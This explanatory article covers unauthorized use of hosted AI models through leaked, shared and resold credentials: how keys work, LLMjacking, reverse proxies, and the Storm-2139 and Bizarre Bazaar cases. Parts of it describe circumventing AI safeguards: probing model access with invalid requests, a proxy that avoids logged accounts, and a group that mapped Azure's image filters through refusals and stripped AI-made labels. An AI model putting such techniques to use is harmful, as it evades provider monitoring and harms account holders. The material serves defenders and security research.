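# Unauthorized use of hosted AI models through leaked, shared and resold access

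## How a hosted model decides who may use it

Unauthorized use of a hosted AI model means use by anyone the provider has not accepted as a customer or a customer's user. A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or of a cloud company working with the developer. Users send text over the internet and receive the model's answers, but never hold a copy of the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell their strongest models this way, both to businesses that build them into products and to individuals who pay by the month. Outsiders get in through other people's access. Some find a key that a programmer published by mistake or steal a login from a badly secured laptop. Others borrow a contractor's access or rent a share of an account that a reseller splits among many buyers. Such cases first drew notice in 2023, and a resale trade has since grown around them.

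A provider decides whether to answer each request by checking a credential, which is anything the system accepts as proof of the right to use it, such as a password or a key. The check is fast and hard to fool, but it shows only that the sender holds a valid credential for a particular account. The provider depends on the account holder to learn who the sender is.

### One model, many tenants

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, loaded onto specialized processors. A separate copy for each customer would sit idle most of the day, so providers let many customers, called tenants, share the same copies, an arrangement known as multi-tenancy. Servers commonly process requests from several tenants in one batch. The weights are the same for every tenant and do not change between requests, so nothing inside the model distinguishes one tenant from another. The software around the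 model keeps tenants apart by attaching an account to each request and returning each answer to the tenant that sent the request.

Cloud platforms add a further layer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells models from several developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. For each developer, AWS sets up an account of its own in every region where Bedrock operates, and copies the developer's software into it. Anthropic's Claude models therefore run in several places under different operators, and each place has its own keys. A single request goes through roughly the same steps in all of them:

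1. A program sends the request, which contains the text for the model, the name of the model and a credential. For Anthropic's own service the credential is often an API key, a long secret string that travels in a part of the request known as the authorization header, as Anthropic's *Authentication* guide explains.
2. The provider's server looks the credential up and finds the account behind it, along with any restrictions on what it may do. If the lookup fails, the server refuses the request. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, assigned the error code 401 to a token that has expired or that the issuer has revoked, and 403 to a valid token without the necessary privileges.
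3. The server compares the account's recent use with its limits and checks that it can charge the account. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company may also require customers to buy credits in advance.
4. The model processes the text, without the credential. Automated filters may examine what goes in and what comes out.
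5. The server writes a record. The sample entry in AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* lists the account number, the role that made the call, the model, and a count of 25 tokens in and 150 out.

Identity enters this sequence only at the second step. The limits, the bill and the record all follow from whichever account the lookup returned.

### What each credential proves, and for how long

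An API key proves that the sender holds a string the provider issued to a particular account. The customer largely decides how long the key stays valid. Anyone who creates a key in Anthropic's console chooses a lifetime of 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days or another period, or "never" if the organization has set no maximum, and nobody can change the choice later. Anthropic now recommends tying each key to a user or to a service account, which is an identity for a program, so that the key stops working when the customer removes that identity. Its older workspace keys act as what Anthropic calls "no one", and they keep working after the employee who created them has left.

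A session token is a temporary credential that a browser or app stores after its user logs in. It proves that someone has already logged in, so anyone who copies it can skip both the password and the second factor. In Jones and Hardt's sample exchange, an access token lasts one hour but comes with a second token for obtaining fresh ones, so access may last much longer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a theft that Google reported in August 2025, in which attackers stole such tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to extract large volumes of those companies' data, mainly to find further credentials, including keys to AWS accounts.

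Cloud-account credentials let the holder act as an identity inside a customer's cloud account. Depending on that identity's permissions, they may give access to storage and databases as well as AI models. AWS also issues keys that work only for Bedrock, and its *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work* describes two types. A short-term key lasts at most 12 hours, works in one region and has the permissions of whoever generated it. The creator of a long-term key sets its expiry, and AWS creates a new cloud user for it. AWS recommends long-term keys only for trying out the service.

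A flat-fee subscriber proves the right to use a hosted model by logging in, and keeps that right as long as the subscription automatically renews. Anthropic puts its Free, Pro and Max plans under a consumer contract and its API, Team and Enterprise products under a commercial one. The consumer contract is stricter about who may use an account. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar subscribers from sharing a login, making the account available to anyone else, or using it through automated means without an API key or explicit permission. The rules are probably stricter because a customer who pays by the token pays for any extra users' usage, whereas ten people sharing a flat-fee plan can use up to ten times as much computing for the same fee, within any usage caps.

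API keys and most session tokens are bearer credentials. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that "any party in possession of the token" can use as any other possessor can, without proving anything further. This is convenient because a program can run unattended with only a string in its settings. But the credential identifies only an account, not who is using it. If five colleagues use one person's key, Anthropic's records show all their requests under that person's account.

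Cloud companies offer a stricter method, in which a program uses its secret to compute a signature for each request and never transmits the secret. AWS's *Authentication* page for Claude Platform on AWS, another route to Claude through Amazon, lists signing as the primary method and bearer keys as a simpler one for local development and scripts. Signing keeps the secret from anyone who intercepts a request, but a thief who copies the secret from the signing machine can still sign valid requests.

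### The trust chain

The provider checks only the account, but whoever sends a request may be several steps removed from the account holder. A contractor may hold the customer's key and pass it to its staff. The customer may also have bought access through a cloud platform rather than from the developer. Each party in this trust chain vouches for the next, usually without the others seeing how carefully it checked.

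When a model runs on a cloud platform, its developer may see little of how customers use it. AWS keeps model developers out of the Bedrock accounts in which their models run, so they cannot read Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts. However, the software news site InfoQ (2026) reported in June, in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, that customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. AWS no longer sends this data to Anthropic. According to its *Data retention* page, AWS now keeps the data itself for up to 30 days for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and its own staff may review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. For an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing. Anthropic can therefore set conditions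 for monitoring on Bedrock but relies on AWS to carry them out.

The next link is between the seller of access (AWS, or Anthropic when it sells directly) and the customer. The seller knows the customer as an account with a contact address and a means of payment, and relies on contractual duties for the rest. Under Anthropic's published commercial terms, the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, pays the fees the account incurs, and must promptly report if it believes somebody has compromised the account. It must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify its identity and its use of the service. Anthropic (2024) had customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud sign separate terms that made them responsible for securing their Google accounts.

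The seller can check the traffic. AWS may run automated detection of abuse. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that when AWS finds something, it emails questions to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who does not respond. If that address belongs to an administrator who has left, the customer may not learn of the inquiry until the service stops.

The providers' terms differ on what access a customer may give a contractor. Anthropic lets business customers use its models to power products for their own customers and end users, and forbids resale without its approval. OpenAI's *Business Terms* also allow customers to serve end users through an application, but forbid them to make access credentials available to third parties, let several people share an individual login, or buy, sell or transfer API keys. OpenAI's Services Agreement repeats the ban on trading keys and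 also bans circumventing rate limits. A contractor who works through the customer's own application stays within these rules. On a plain reading of OpenAI's wording, a contractor who receives the key itself is a third party, and the customer had no right to share it. Customers probably do this often, because emailing a key is quicker than setting up an identity for an outside firm. The customer can check its bill and logs, and can separate the contractor's use from everyone else's if it gave the contractor its own key, but it cannot see which of the contractor's people made a given call.

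Only the contractor knows its employees by name. It has employment contracts, perhaps some control over their laptops, and a reason to know who is working on which project, but it doesn't control the key. When an employee leaves, the contractor can collect the laptop, but a copied key works until someone with authority over the customer's account disables it, and the customer may not know that anybody has left. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI about outside firms that test AI models, list this among their main risks. They call it access persistence, meaning that a third party's access stays active after its authorized period and an adversary exploits it.

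### One request, five parties

Suppose an insurer uses Claude Fable 5.2 through Bedrock and hires a software firm to build a tool for handling claims. The insurer's administrator creates a long-term Bedrock key and emails it to the firm's project manager, who passes it to a developer. The developer then sends Claude a request from home.

Anthropic receives nothing it can read from this request. AWS receives the key, finds the cloud user it created with the key, and charges the insurer. AWS's audit service, CloudTrail, can record the call, and AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* shows a sample record. The sample includes the time to the second, the account number, a cloud user named "userxyz", the internet address the call came from, the client software, the model, and a note that the caller used a bearer key. It does not include the prompt, the answer or the key, and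 AWS's *API keys reference* confirms that the company does not log the key.

Whether the insurer has this record depends on which of Bedrock's two kinds of web address receives the requests. At one, calls to models go into the customer's audit log by default and free of charge. At the other, the customer must switch the logging on and pay for it. The text of prompts and answers goes into a separate log, which AWS leaves off by default and which covers only the first kind of address. Bedrock fills in every field of that log except an optional set of labels, which the caller supplies. The insurer could ask the contractor to put a developer's name there, but it would have to trust whoever typed the name.

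| What a party could learn about the request | Anthropic | AWS | Insurer | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's account | No | Yes | Yes | Only from the insurer |
| Cloud user behind the key | No | Yes | Yes, if its audit log covers the call | Only from the insurer |
| Time and internet address | No | Yes | Yes, if its audit log covers the call | Only if it monitors the developer's computer |
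| Prompt and answer | No | For up to 30 days | Only with the second log switched on | Only if it monitors the developer's computer |
| The developer's name | No | No | Only from the firm | Yes, if it noted who received the key |

The fifth party, the developer, knows all of this except perhaps whose account pays. To find out who wrote the prompt, AWS would have to email the insurer, which would match the cloud user to the contractor and ask the project manager, who would have to rely on memory. If a thief had copied the key from the developer's laptop, the same steps would lead to the developer, who would truthfully deny writing the prompt. An unfamiliar internet address might be the only sign of the theft, and it is a weak one, since developers travel and work from home.

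If the insurer bought access directly from Anthropic, the chain would be one link shorter, because Anthropic would run the model itself. But its record of the key would still not identify the person using the model. Anthropic's *API Keys* reference shows that the record names the user or service account that created the key, which here is the insurer's administrator.

### Theft, sharing and resale

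Because the records look alike, the useful way to distinguish kinds of unauthorized use is by what the account holder knows and who makes money. In theft, someone copies a credential and uses it without the holder's knowledge. Security researchers call this LLMjacking when the thief runs AI models on the victim's account. In sharing, the holder allows the use, as when a subscriber gives a friend a password or an employee lends a key to a colleague at another company. In resale, the holder or a middleman profits, for example by renting out seats on a subscription or by running a relay, a server that takes requests from its own paying users and passes them to the provider under other accounts.

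The cases can overlap. When a thief sells a stolen key, the key's holder is the victim of a theft and the buyer takes part in a resale, possibly believing the seller is legitimate. An account opened under a false name fits none of the three cases, because the holder and the intruder are the same person.

The distinction matters because providers' contracts rely heavily on the account holder to report compromise. A victim of theft has good reason to report it once an unexpected bill arrives, although the terms leave the customer liable for the fees in the meantime. Someone who shares an account gains nothing by reporting it, and a reseller would lose business. The duty to report therefore helps most against theft and does almost nothing to prevent resale by the account holder.

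Unauthorized access to a hosted model is different from theft of a model's weights, which gives the thief a copy to run anywhere. In early 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. After that, Meta could not cut off access by closing an account. Someone with a stolen key to a hosted model can only send requests, and loses that ability when the customer or provider disables the key. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is harder to classify because an outsider can do it through ordinary requests. Hurel and colleagues count it as a form of model theft, but it is simpler to treat it as one of the things people do with access, however they got it.

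The other is jailbreaking, in which a user writes inputs that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Hurel and colleagues note that a jailbreak leaves the model itself unchanged and that its effect ends with the session. Jailbreaking and unauthorized access can each happen without the other, since a paying customer can jailbreak a model and a person using a stolen key may ask only for help with homework. But jailbreaking is less risky with stolen access, because any ban falls on the account's owner.

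The most immediate harm is financial. A customer who pays by the token also pays for the intruder's use, while on a flat-fee plan the provider bears much of the extra cost. Unauthorized use also makes activity harder to trace. Providers look for misuse partly by watching how each account behaves over time, which works poorly when many strangers share one account or one stranger spreads requests over many. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) warned in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that gateways, programs that hold keys to several AI providers and route requests among them, could be misused to resell unauthorized access and hide individual traffic from safety monitoring. Finally, some models are not on general sale. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in 2026, and an outsider with a working credential from one of them could use the model without being selected.

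## Leaked keys and the first shared proxies, from 2023

The first widely noticed route began with keys that their owners had published by accident. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and at first admitted developers from a waiting list, so some people who wanted to build on the model could not yet buy access. Others did not want to pay by the token. Working keys were easy to find. Programmers often type a key straight into their code while testing it, a practice called hardcoding, and then upload the code to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. If the project is public, anyone can search it for strings in the format of an OpenAI key. Deleting the line afterwards helps little, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of the file.

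A copied key stops working once its owner notices the bill and disables it, and until then the provider limits how fast the account can send requests. People got around both limits with a reverse proxy, a relay that its operator loads with many keys. The proxy attaches one of them to each user's request before passing the request on to OpenAI. The first widely copied program of this kind, OAI Reverse Proxy, dates from April 2023. Its code was open, so anyone could run a copy.

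A proxy hides its users from the provider, which sees a valid key and the same internet address for all of them. The key's owner sees a growing bill. Users don't see the key and may not know whether the operator bought or stole it. Only the operator can tell the users apart, and the operator can read everything they send. The software also has lawful uses, such as a company running a proxy over keys it pays for. Similar tools have since multiplied. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 513 open-source projects that repackage the free versions of AI services, 93% of them created in 2026.

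### The attack behind the word "LLMjacking"

In May 2024 the cloud-security company Sysdig named the practice in *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), which described an intrusion its researchers had tracked. The attackers reached an AI model through a website. They entered its server through a security flaw, public since 2021, in an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. There they found and copied credentials for the owner's cloud account. That account could run AI models itself, so the attackers did not need to look for a published AI key.

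The attackers then used a script to find out which AI services the credentials could access. It could check ten, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and the platforms through which Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to models. The checks used no real prompts. On Amazon Bedrock, the attackers asked Claude for an answer of an impossible length. An account without access to Claude would have been refused, but this one received an error about the length, so the attackers knew that Claude was available. Such a test adds nothing to the bill, so the owner could have noticed it only in the audit log. Brucato published a rule that flags this error there.

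The attackers also checked whether the account's owner had switched on Bedrock's log of prompts and answers. OAI Reverse Proxy's developers said the proxy would not use any AWS key with this logging switched on, to protect users' "privacy". As a result, the proxy favored the accounts of victims who were least able to find out what strangers had done with them.

Sysdig concluded that the attackers meant to sell access to other criminals, mainly because a program identifying itself as OAI Reverse Proxy had tried to use models with the stolen credentials. This is good evidence that somebody was pooling accounts but weaker evidence of a sale, since Sysdig reported no prices, customers or payments. Brucato also mentioned that the attackers might have wanted to extract a model's training data. Investigators have since documented sellers with published monthly prices, so the guess about resale was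 reasonable.

### What $46,000 a day measured

Brucato's report is often cited for its estimate that an attack like this could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. This was a 2024 calculation of the worst case for Claude 2, not a bill that anyone had received. AWS charged $0.008 for 1,000 tokens of input and $0.024 for 1,000 tokens of output, an average of $0.016 if the attacker used equal amounts of each. A customer could process at most 500,000 tokens a minute in one region. Brucato assumed that the attacker would reach this limit in four regions and stay there all day:

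500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

The same traffic would cost $23,040 if it were all input and $69,120 if it were all output. The provider's rate limit capped the loss, whatever the customer had planned to spend. An attacker who used up the whole limit would also block the customer's own use of the models.

Attacks became more common soon afterwards. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, published in September 2024, described a tenfold rise in requests during July within the activity Sysdig could observe. Actual charges have since exceeded the estimate. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), Google's threat researchers and its incident-response unit, Mandiant, found that intruders had sometimes run up more than $100,000 in a single day. In some attacks the total reached $1 million before the intruders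 lost access. The same researchers say stolen model access can produce a very large bill within hours, whereas cryptojacking, in which intruders use a victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency, drains resources slowly.

### How keys leak today

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* has the largest recent count of exposed keys. GitGuardian sells tools that find exposed credentials, and it scans the changes that programmers upload to public projects on GitHub. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new hardcoded credentials, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. The number of uploaded changes rose by only 43%, so growth in code doesn't fully explain the increase in leaked AI credentials.

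GitGuardian's count of 1.3 million includes keys to search and database services that programmers use alongside AI models, and many exposed keys no longer work. In one set of configuration files for connecting AI models to other tools, GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials, of which 2,117 still worked. But of the credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% were still valid when it retested them in January 2026.

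GitHub's push protection blocks uploads that contain a key, but only if it recognizes the key's format, so new providers' keys get through until it recognizes them. GitGuardian gives the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, with 113,000 leaked keys in 2025. AI coding assistants also contributed to the leaks. Changes that programmers made with Anthropic's Claude Code contained a credential 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for all public changes. The gap had closed by December, and it was probably due in part to size, because the assisted changes had about twice as many lines for much of the year.

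Keys also leak from published websites. Developers commonly use a tool that merges a site's program files into one bundle, which the site sends to every visitor's browser. If one of those files contains a key, every visitor receives it. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, examined about 10 million websites as a browser would load them and tested the keys they found against 14 services. They found 1,748 working credentials, including 181 for OpenAI, the only AI developer among the 14. Another 856 strings in the format of an OpenAI key no longer worked. About a quarter of the OpenAI keys appeared in files that sites had loaded from elsewhere, so the sites' owners might not have known they were there.

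Demir and colleagues then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number of exposures on the sites had halved, and exposures of OpenAI keys had fallen by 71%. But the number of credentials that still worked fell by only 26%. Many owners had removed the key from the page without disabling it, so anyone who had copied it earlier or found it in an archived copy of the page could still use it.

Phone apps also expose access to AI models. In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) intercepted the traffic of 444 free iPhone apps with AI features. They found that 282 apps exposed a credential or an open route to a model, and confirmed that outsiders could fully exploit 146 of them. Only 19% of the 282 sent a plain API key. Another 33% passed requests through the developer's own server, which hid the key but accepted requests from anyone. The remaining 48% used temporary tokens, which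 should be safer, but some servers accepted expired tokens or issued ones that lasted up to 100 years.

Hiding the key does not prevent unauthorized use if the developer's server does not check who is sending requests. The AI provider cannot detect the failure, because every request arrives from the developer's server with a valid key. Three months after Gao and colleagues warned the developers, 28% of the apps showed signs of a fix. Fixing an open server takes more work than disabling a leaked key, because the developer has to build a proper login.

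The newest place where keys leak is the agent skill, an add-on that gives an AI agent instructions and code for a task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports leaks in 520 of 17,022 skills. Most came from debugging messages, which programmers have long printed while testing. An agent's software feeds printed text back to the model, so a key in a debugging message becomes part of the conversation.

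### Google keys that turned into credentials

In all these cases somebody mishandled a secret. But in February 2026, *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, by Leon of Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for exposed credentials, described thousands of keys whose owners had followed Google's instructions. For more than a decade, Google had told developers that certain API keys were not secrets. Its instructions for Maps, for example, told developers to paste a key into the code of a web page, where any visitor could read it. Google used the key to identify which project to bill, and an outsider gained little by copying it.

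Google's Gemini models accept the same kind of key. When someone enabled Gemini for a project, the project's existing unrestricted keys could use it too, including any that had been public for years. Google sent no warning. An outsider who copied such a key from a web page could run models at the project's expense and read files and other text that the project's developers had stored with Gemini.

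The design error was to use the same kind of key as a billing label, which has to be public if it sits in a web page, and as a credential, which has to be secret. By default a new key was also "unrestricted", so it worked for every service switched on in the project, then or later. The person who published the Maps key and the person who turned on Gemini might be different employees, acting years apart, and neither would have reason to think about the other's decision. Only Google's system had a record of both actions.

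Leon searched the November 2025 version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys that could reach Gemini. Their owners included financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini service existed, and Leon used it to get a list of Gemini models. The true number of keys is probably higher, because Common Crawl does not run the scripts on a page, and Demir and colleagues show that many keys appear only when a browser runs them. PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* cites a scan in which the security firm Quokka found Google keys in 39.5% of 250,000 phone apps, though an app's key can reach Gemini only if its project has Gemini switched on and no restriction on the key prevents it.

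Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on November 21, 2025. Four days later Google replied that the system was working as intended. It changed its position after Truffle Security showed it examples from Google's own websites, and on December 2 it reclassified the report from a "Customer Issue" to a "Bug". Google began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini that month, but it was still working on the underlying cause when Leon published.

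The main fix came in the summer of 2026, when Google announced that Gemini had stopped accepting unrestricted keys as of June 19. New keys from Google's AI Studio are now "authorization keys," which belong to a service account and by default work only for Gemini. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) agrees that this solves the core problem, since switching on Gemini no longer turns an old Maps key into a credential. Google had also planned to reject all older-style keys in September, even restricted ones. But it removed the notice of this plan on September 26, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, which tracks changes to the documentation. The new keys are still bearer credentials, so a thief can use a stolen one.

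### Who pays

A small software company in Mexico usually spent about $180 a month on Gemini, but over two days in February 2026 its account ran up $82,314.44 in charges for text and images from Gemini 3 Pro. One of its developers described the bill on Reddit. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reported that the company expected to go bankrupt if it had to pay, and TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reported that the developers feared even a third of the sum could ruin them.

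A Google representative pointed the company to the "Shared Responsibility Model", a standard division of duties in cloud computing. The provider secures the machines and the service, and the customer secures its own credentials. The rule is reasonable because the customer decides where to store the key and who may have it, and the provider can see neither. The provider also uses computing power to serve the thief's requests. If it forgave every disputed bill, customers would have less reason to guard their keys, and a dishonest customer could report its own use as theft.

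The developers replied that a more than 450-fold jump was not normal variability, and that Google should have had basic safeguards to stop it. This is a strong point because it holds no matter who lost the key. Google could see the usage as it happened, while a customer has to wait for billing data. TechRadar's *$15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* describes another case, in which a developer disabled the key within minutes of a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because the reports lagged behind the usage. An alert is therefore much weaker protection than a cap that stops the spending.

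Some customers could also answer that they had followed Google's instructions for handling the key. Malwarebytes' *Public Google API keys can be used to expose Gemini AI data* (2026) compares the problem with password reuse, but users who reuse passwords ignore warnings from every service, whereas Google's guidance had said that Maps keys were safe to publish. Not everyone who receives a large bill can give this answer. Truffle Security links the Mexican company's loss to its own finding, but how the thief obtained that key is disputed. Google's argument about the customer's duty is much stronger if a programmer hardcoded an ordinary Gemini key and uploaded it to GitHub.

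Customers report that Google's support staff apply a different test. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, a customer billed $6,909 quotes a support agent saying that any use "not caused by a direct error on Google's side" generally counts as valid. The customer had created the key during a Google training session and says they never shared it. By the agent's test, the Maps cases should favor the customer, since Google itself classed the cause as a bug. Yet in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, another customer was still disputing charges on a Maps key from 2018, years before Gemini existed. In early March, Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reported that Google still had not reduced the Mexican company's bill.

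## Stolen access as a resale business, 2025 to 2026

In May 2024 Sysdig concluded that intruders were pooling stolen accounts to sell access to them, but it had found no seller, price or buyer. Two months later Microsoft found sellers and buyers on its own service. Specialist suppliers and monthly plans have since appeared, and some sellers promise a free replacement when a provider closes an account. Outsiders' knowledge of the trade comes from one lawsuit, investigators called in after break-ins, and the sellers' advertising, which is much less reliable.

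### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that somebody was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft calls the group responsible Storm-2139. It sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December and named four of them in February 2025. The two main accounts, Microsoft's blog post *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) and Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), contain only Microsoft's allegations.

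In the blog post, Microsoft wrote that the group had collected keys which customers had exposed in public places. In court, it said it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys, though the thefts looked systematic and affected several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It also had evidence that at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in breached data. Some victims may therefore have published their keys by accident, while others may have lost them in a break-in. Microsoft told the court that it advises customers to use its login system instead of keys for serious work, but key-based access is the default for most Azure services.

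The group gave its users an app with a page where they described the image they wanted. The app sent each description to a relay running a version of OAI Reverse Proxy, the program that had circulated since 2023. The relay added a stolen key, passed the request to Azure, and sent the image back. It also logged the descriptions and kept a copy of each image on a rented Amazon server.

Azure normally rewrites image descriptions to make them safer and refuses some of them. According to Microsoft, the app tried to prevent the rewriting and reported each refusal so that the group could work out what the filters would allow. The system could also remove the hidden label that marks an image as AI-made. Microsoft says the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

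Azure had further safeguards, but they relied on the customer being the one using the key. Customers had to meet Microsoft's criteria before they could use the service, and a thief with a customer's key could bypass this check. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it normally emails the customer and gives them a chance to explain. In this case the customer had not written the requests and might first have learned of the theft from the email.

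Microsoft divides Storm-2139 into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several levels of service and payment; and users. The four people it named are Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It accuses Yadegarnia of controlling the image app and the other three of running or adapting relays. Yuen's relay allegedly used Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and Krysiak's and Tấn's relays reached several other companies' models as well as Azure's.

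Microsoft also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois, whom it connects to the reverse proxy's code, but kept the right to refile them. Three of the users it sued, who appear to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, apparently had not made any prohibited content and may simply have wanted cheap or free access.

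The size of the business is unknown because Microsoft published neither prices nor revenue. After the court unsealed the case in January 2025, someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers claiming that one proxy had over 3,500 users and that the scheme might have stolen millions from Azure. But Microsoft suspected that several of the emails came from members of the group trying to shift the blame, so the email is weak evidence.

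Microsoft sued people in Iran and Vietnam in a Virginia court. It argued that the court had jurisdiction partly because the relay saved its images on a computer in Virginia, and because the companies that manage the top-level domains the group used are based there. The judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on, which could be done without finding the defendants. Microsoft said members of the group then began to accuse one another, and some published personal details of its lawyers. It took this as a sign of deterrence, but angry chat messages don't show that anyone stopped.

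In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. Nobody appears to have reported a judgment, settlement or arrest since. The legal news service Law360 lists only one article on its page for the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), and that article dates from January 2025.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

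Researchers at Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, set up decoy servers to see who would attack them. Cohen and Fogel (2026) reported about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, an average of 972 a day. This count measures attempts on Pillar's decoys, so it can't be used to estimate how many real organizations lost anything.

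The attackers mainly looked for self-hosted servers, on which an organization runs a model it has downloaded, rather than vendor-hosted models. Common programs for this, such as Ollama and vLLM, can be left open to the internet without a login, so an intruder doesn't need a stolen credential. The owner loses computing power and perhaps private data, and there is no outside provider to notice. Claude and the main GPT and Gemini models can't be downloaded, so they don't run on these servers.

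Attackers also targeted customer-service chatbots that companies had put online with no login or limit on use. If such a chatbot runs on a hosted model, the company pays for whatever strangers ask it. Other attacks searched for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to files, databases and other tools. By late January, scouting for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic. Cohen and Fogel attribute this scouting to a separate group, so the resale operation was probably not behind all 35,000 sessions.

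Cohen and Fogel describe the resale operation as a chain in which bots scan the internet for open AI servers, a second set of machines tests what each server can do, and a marketplace sells access. The tests typically came two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Cohen and Fogel conclude that the marketplace either ran its own scanners or read other people's published results. The evidence about the marketplace is more direct, because its administration page greeted visitors in the name of "Hecker", an alias that the researchers link to an earlier online service.

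The marketplace advertised models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. Unprotected servers running downloaded models could not have supplied the commercial models. Some access may have come from open gateways or chatbots that held a company's keys, and some from stolen keys, but the published findings do not confirm this. Buyers may also have received a cheaper model than the one they paid for.

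Pillar's claim that this was the first attributed LLMjacking campaign with a commercial marketplace is too broad, because Microsoft had named alleged resellers of stolen access 11 months earlier. The new element was the campaign's systematic search for unprotected servers to supply a shop.

### Break-in crews and LLM mixers

Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published the most detailed account of the trade, Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), on November 2. It draws on incidents that Mandiant handled in 2026 at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. The victims had noticed the misuse and sought help, so these cases probably over-represent large losses. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told journalists in Warsaw that Google had seen only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 but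 now saw a whole ecosystem, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*.

Google found that intruders and resellers had begun to specialize. One group breaks into a company's cloud account and gains the ability to run AI models there. Another operates what Google calls an "LLM mixer", a service that pools access from many stolen accounts and sells it to subscribers. A mixer resembles the reverse proxies of 2023 but works more like a business, with software that measures each subscriber's use and hides where requests come from. In one investigation, Google saw two separate groups cooperate in this way against the same company.

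Because the work is divided, no participant needs to know much about the others. The AI provider sees the victim's account, and the victim eventually gets a bill. The intruders know whose account it is but don't need to deal with the people who use it. The mixer knows its subscribers, at least by their payments and requests. A subscriber sees a brand name and a price, and may not know which company is paying for the answers.

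Most of the break-ins in Help Net Security's account of the findings began with a stolen cloud credential, not a key to an AI service. Google's researchers cite a group they track as UNC6993, which got in through a badly configured service-account key and used that access to reach an AI service. The group also tricked people into handing over session tokens through a fake sign-up portal. In TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, Google's researchers say that UNC6993 tried to create more API keys and enable related services in victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. In another case, an intruder used a web address imitating the name of a victim's internal computer to funnel the company's AI access to a reseller.

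### Services that the victim never switched on

A company can suffer this kind of theft even if it doesn't use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders turned on AI services that had been off in the victim's cloud account. Sysdig had already seen attackers trying to enable models in September 2024. A cloud credential with enough permissions lets its holder order new services as well as use existing ones. A company with no AI projects has no normal level of use to compare against, and it may have nobody watching for AI charges. For this reason, Google advises companies to treat any unauthorized activation of an AI service as a critical security event.

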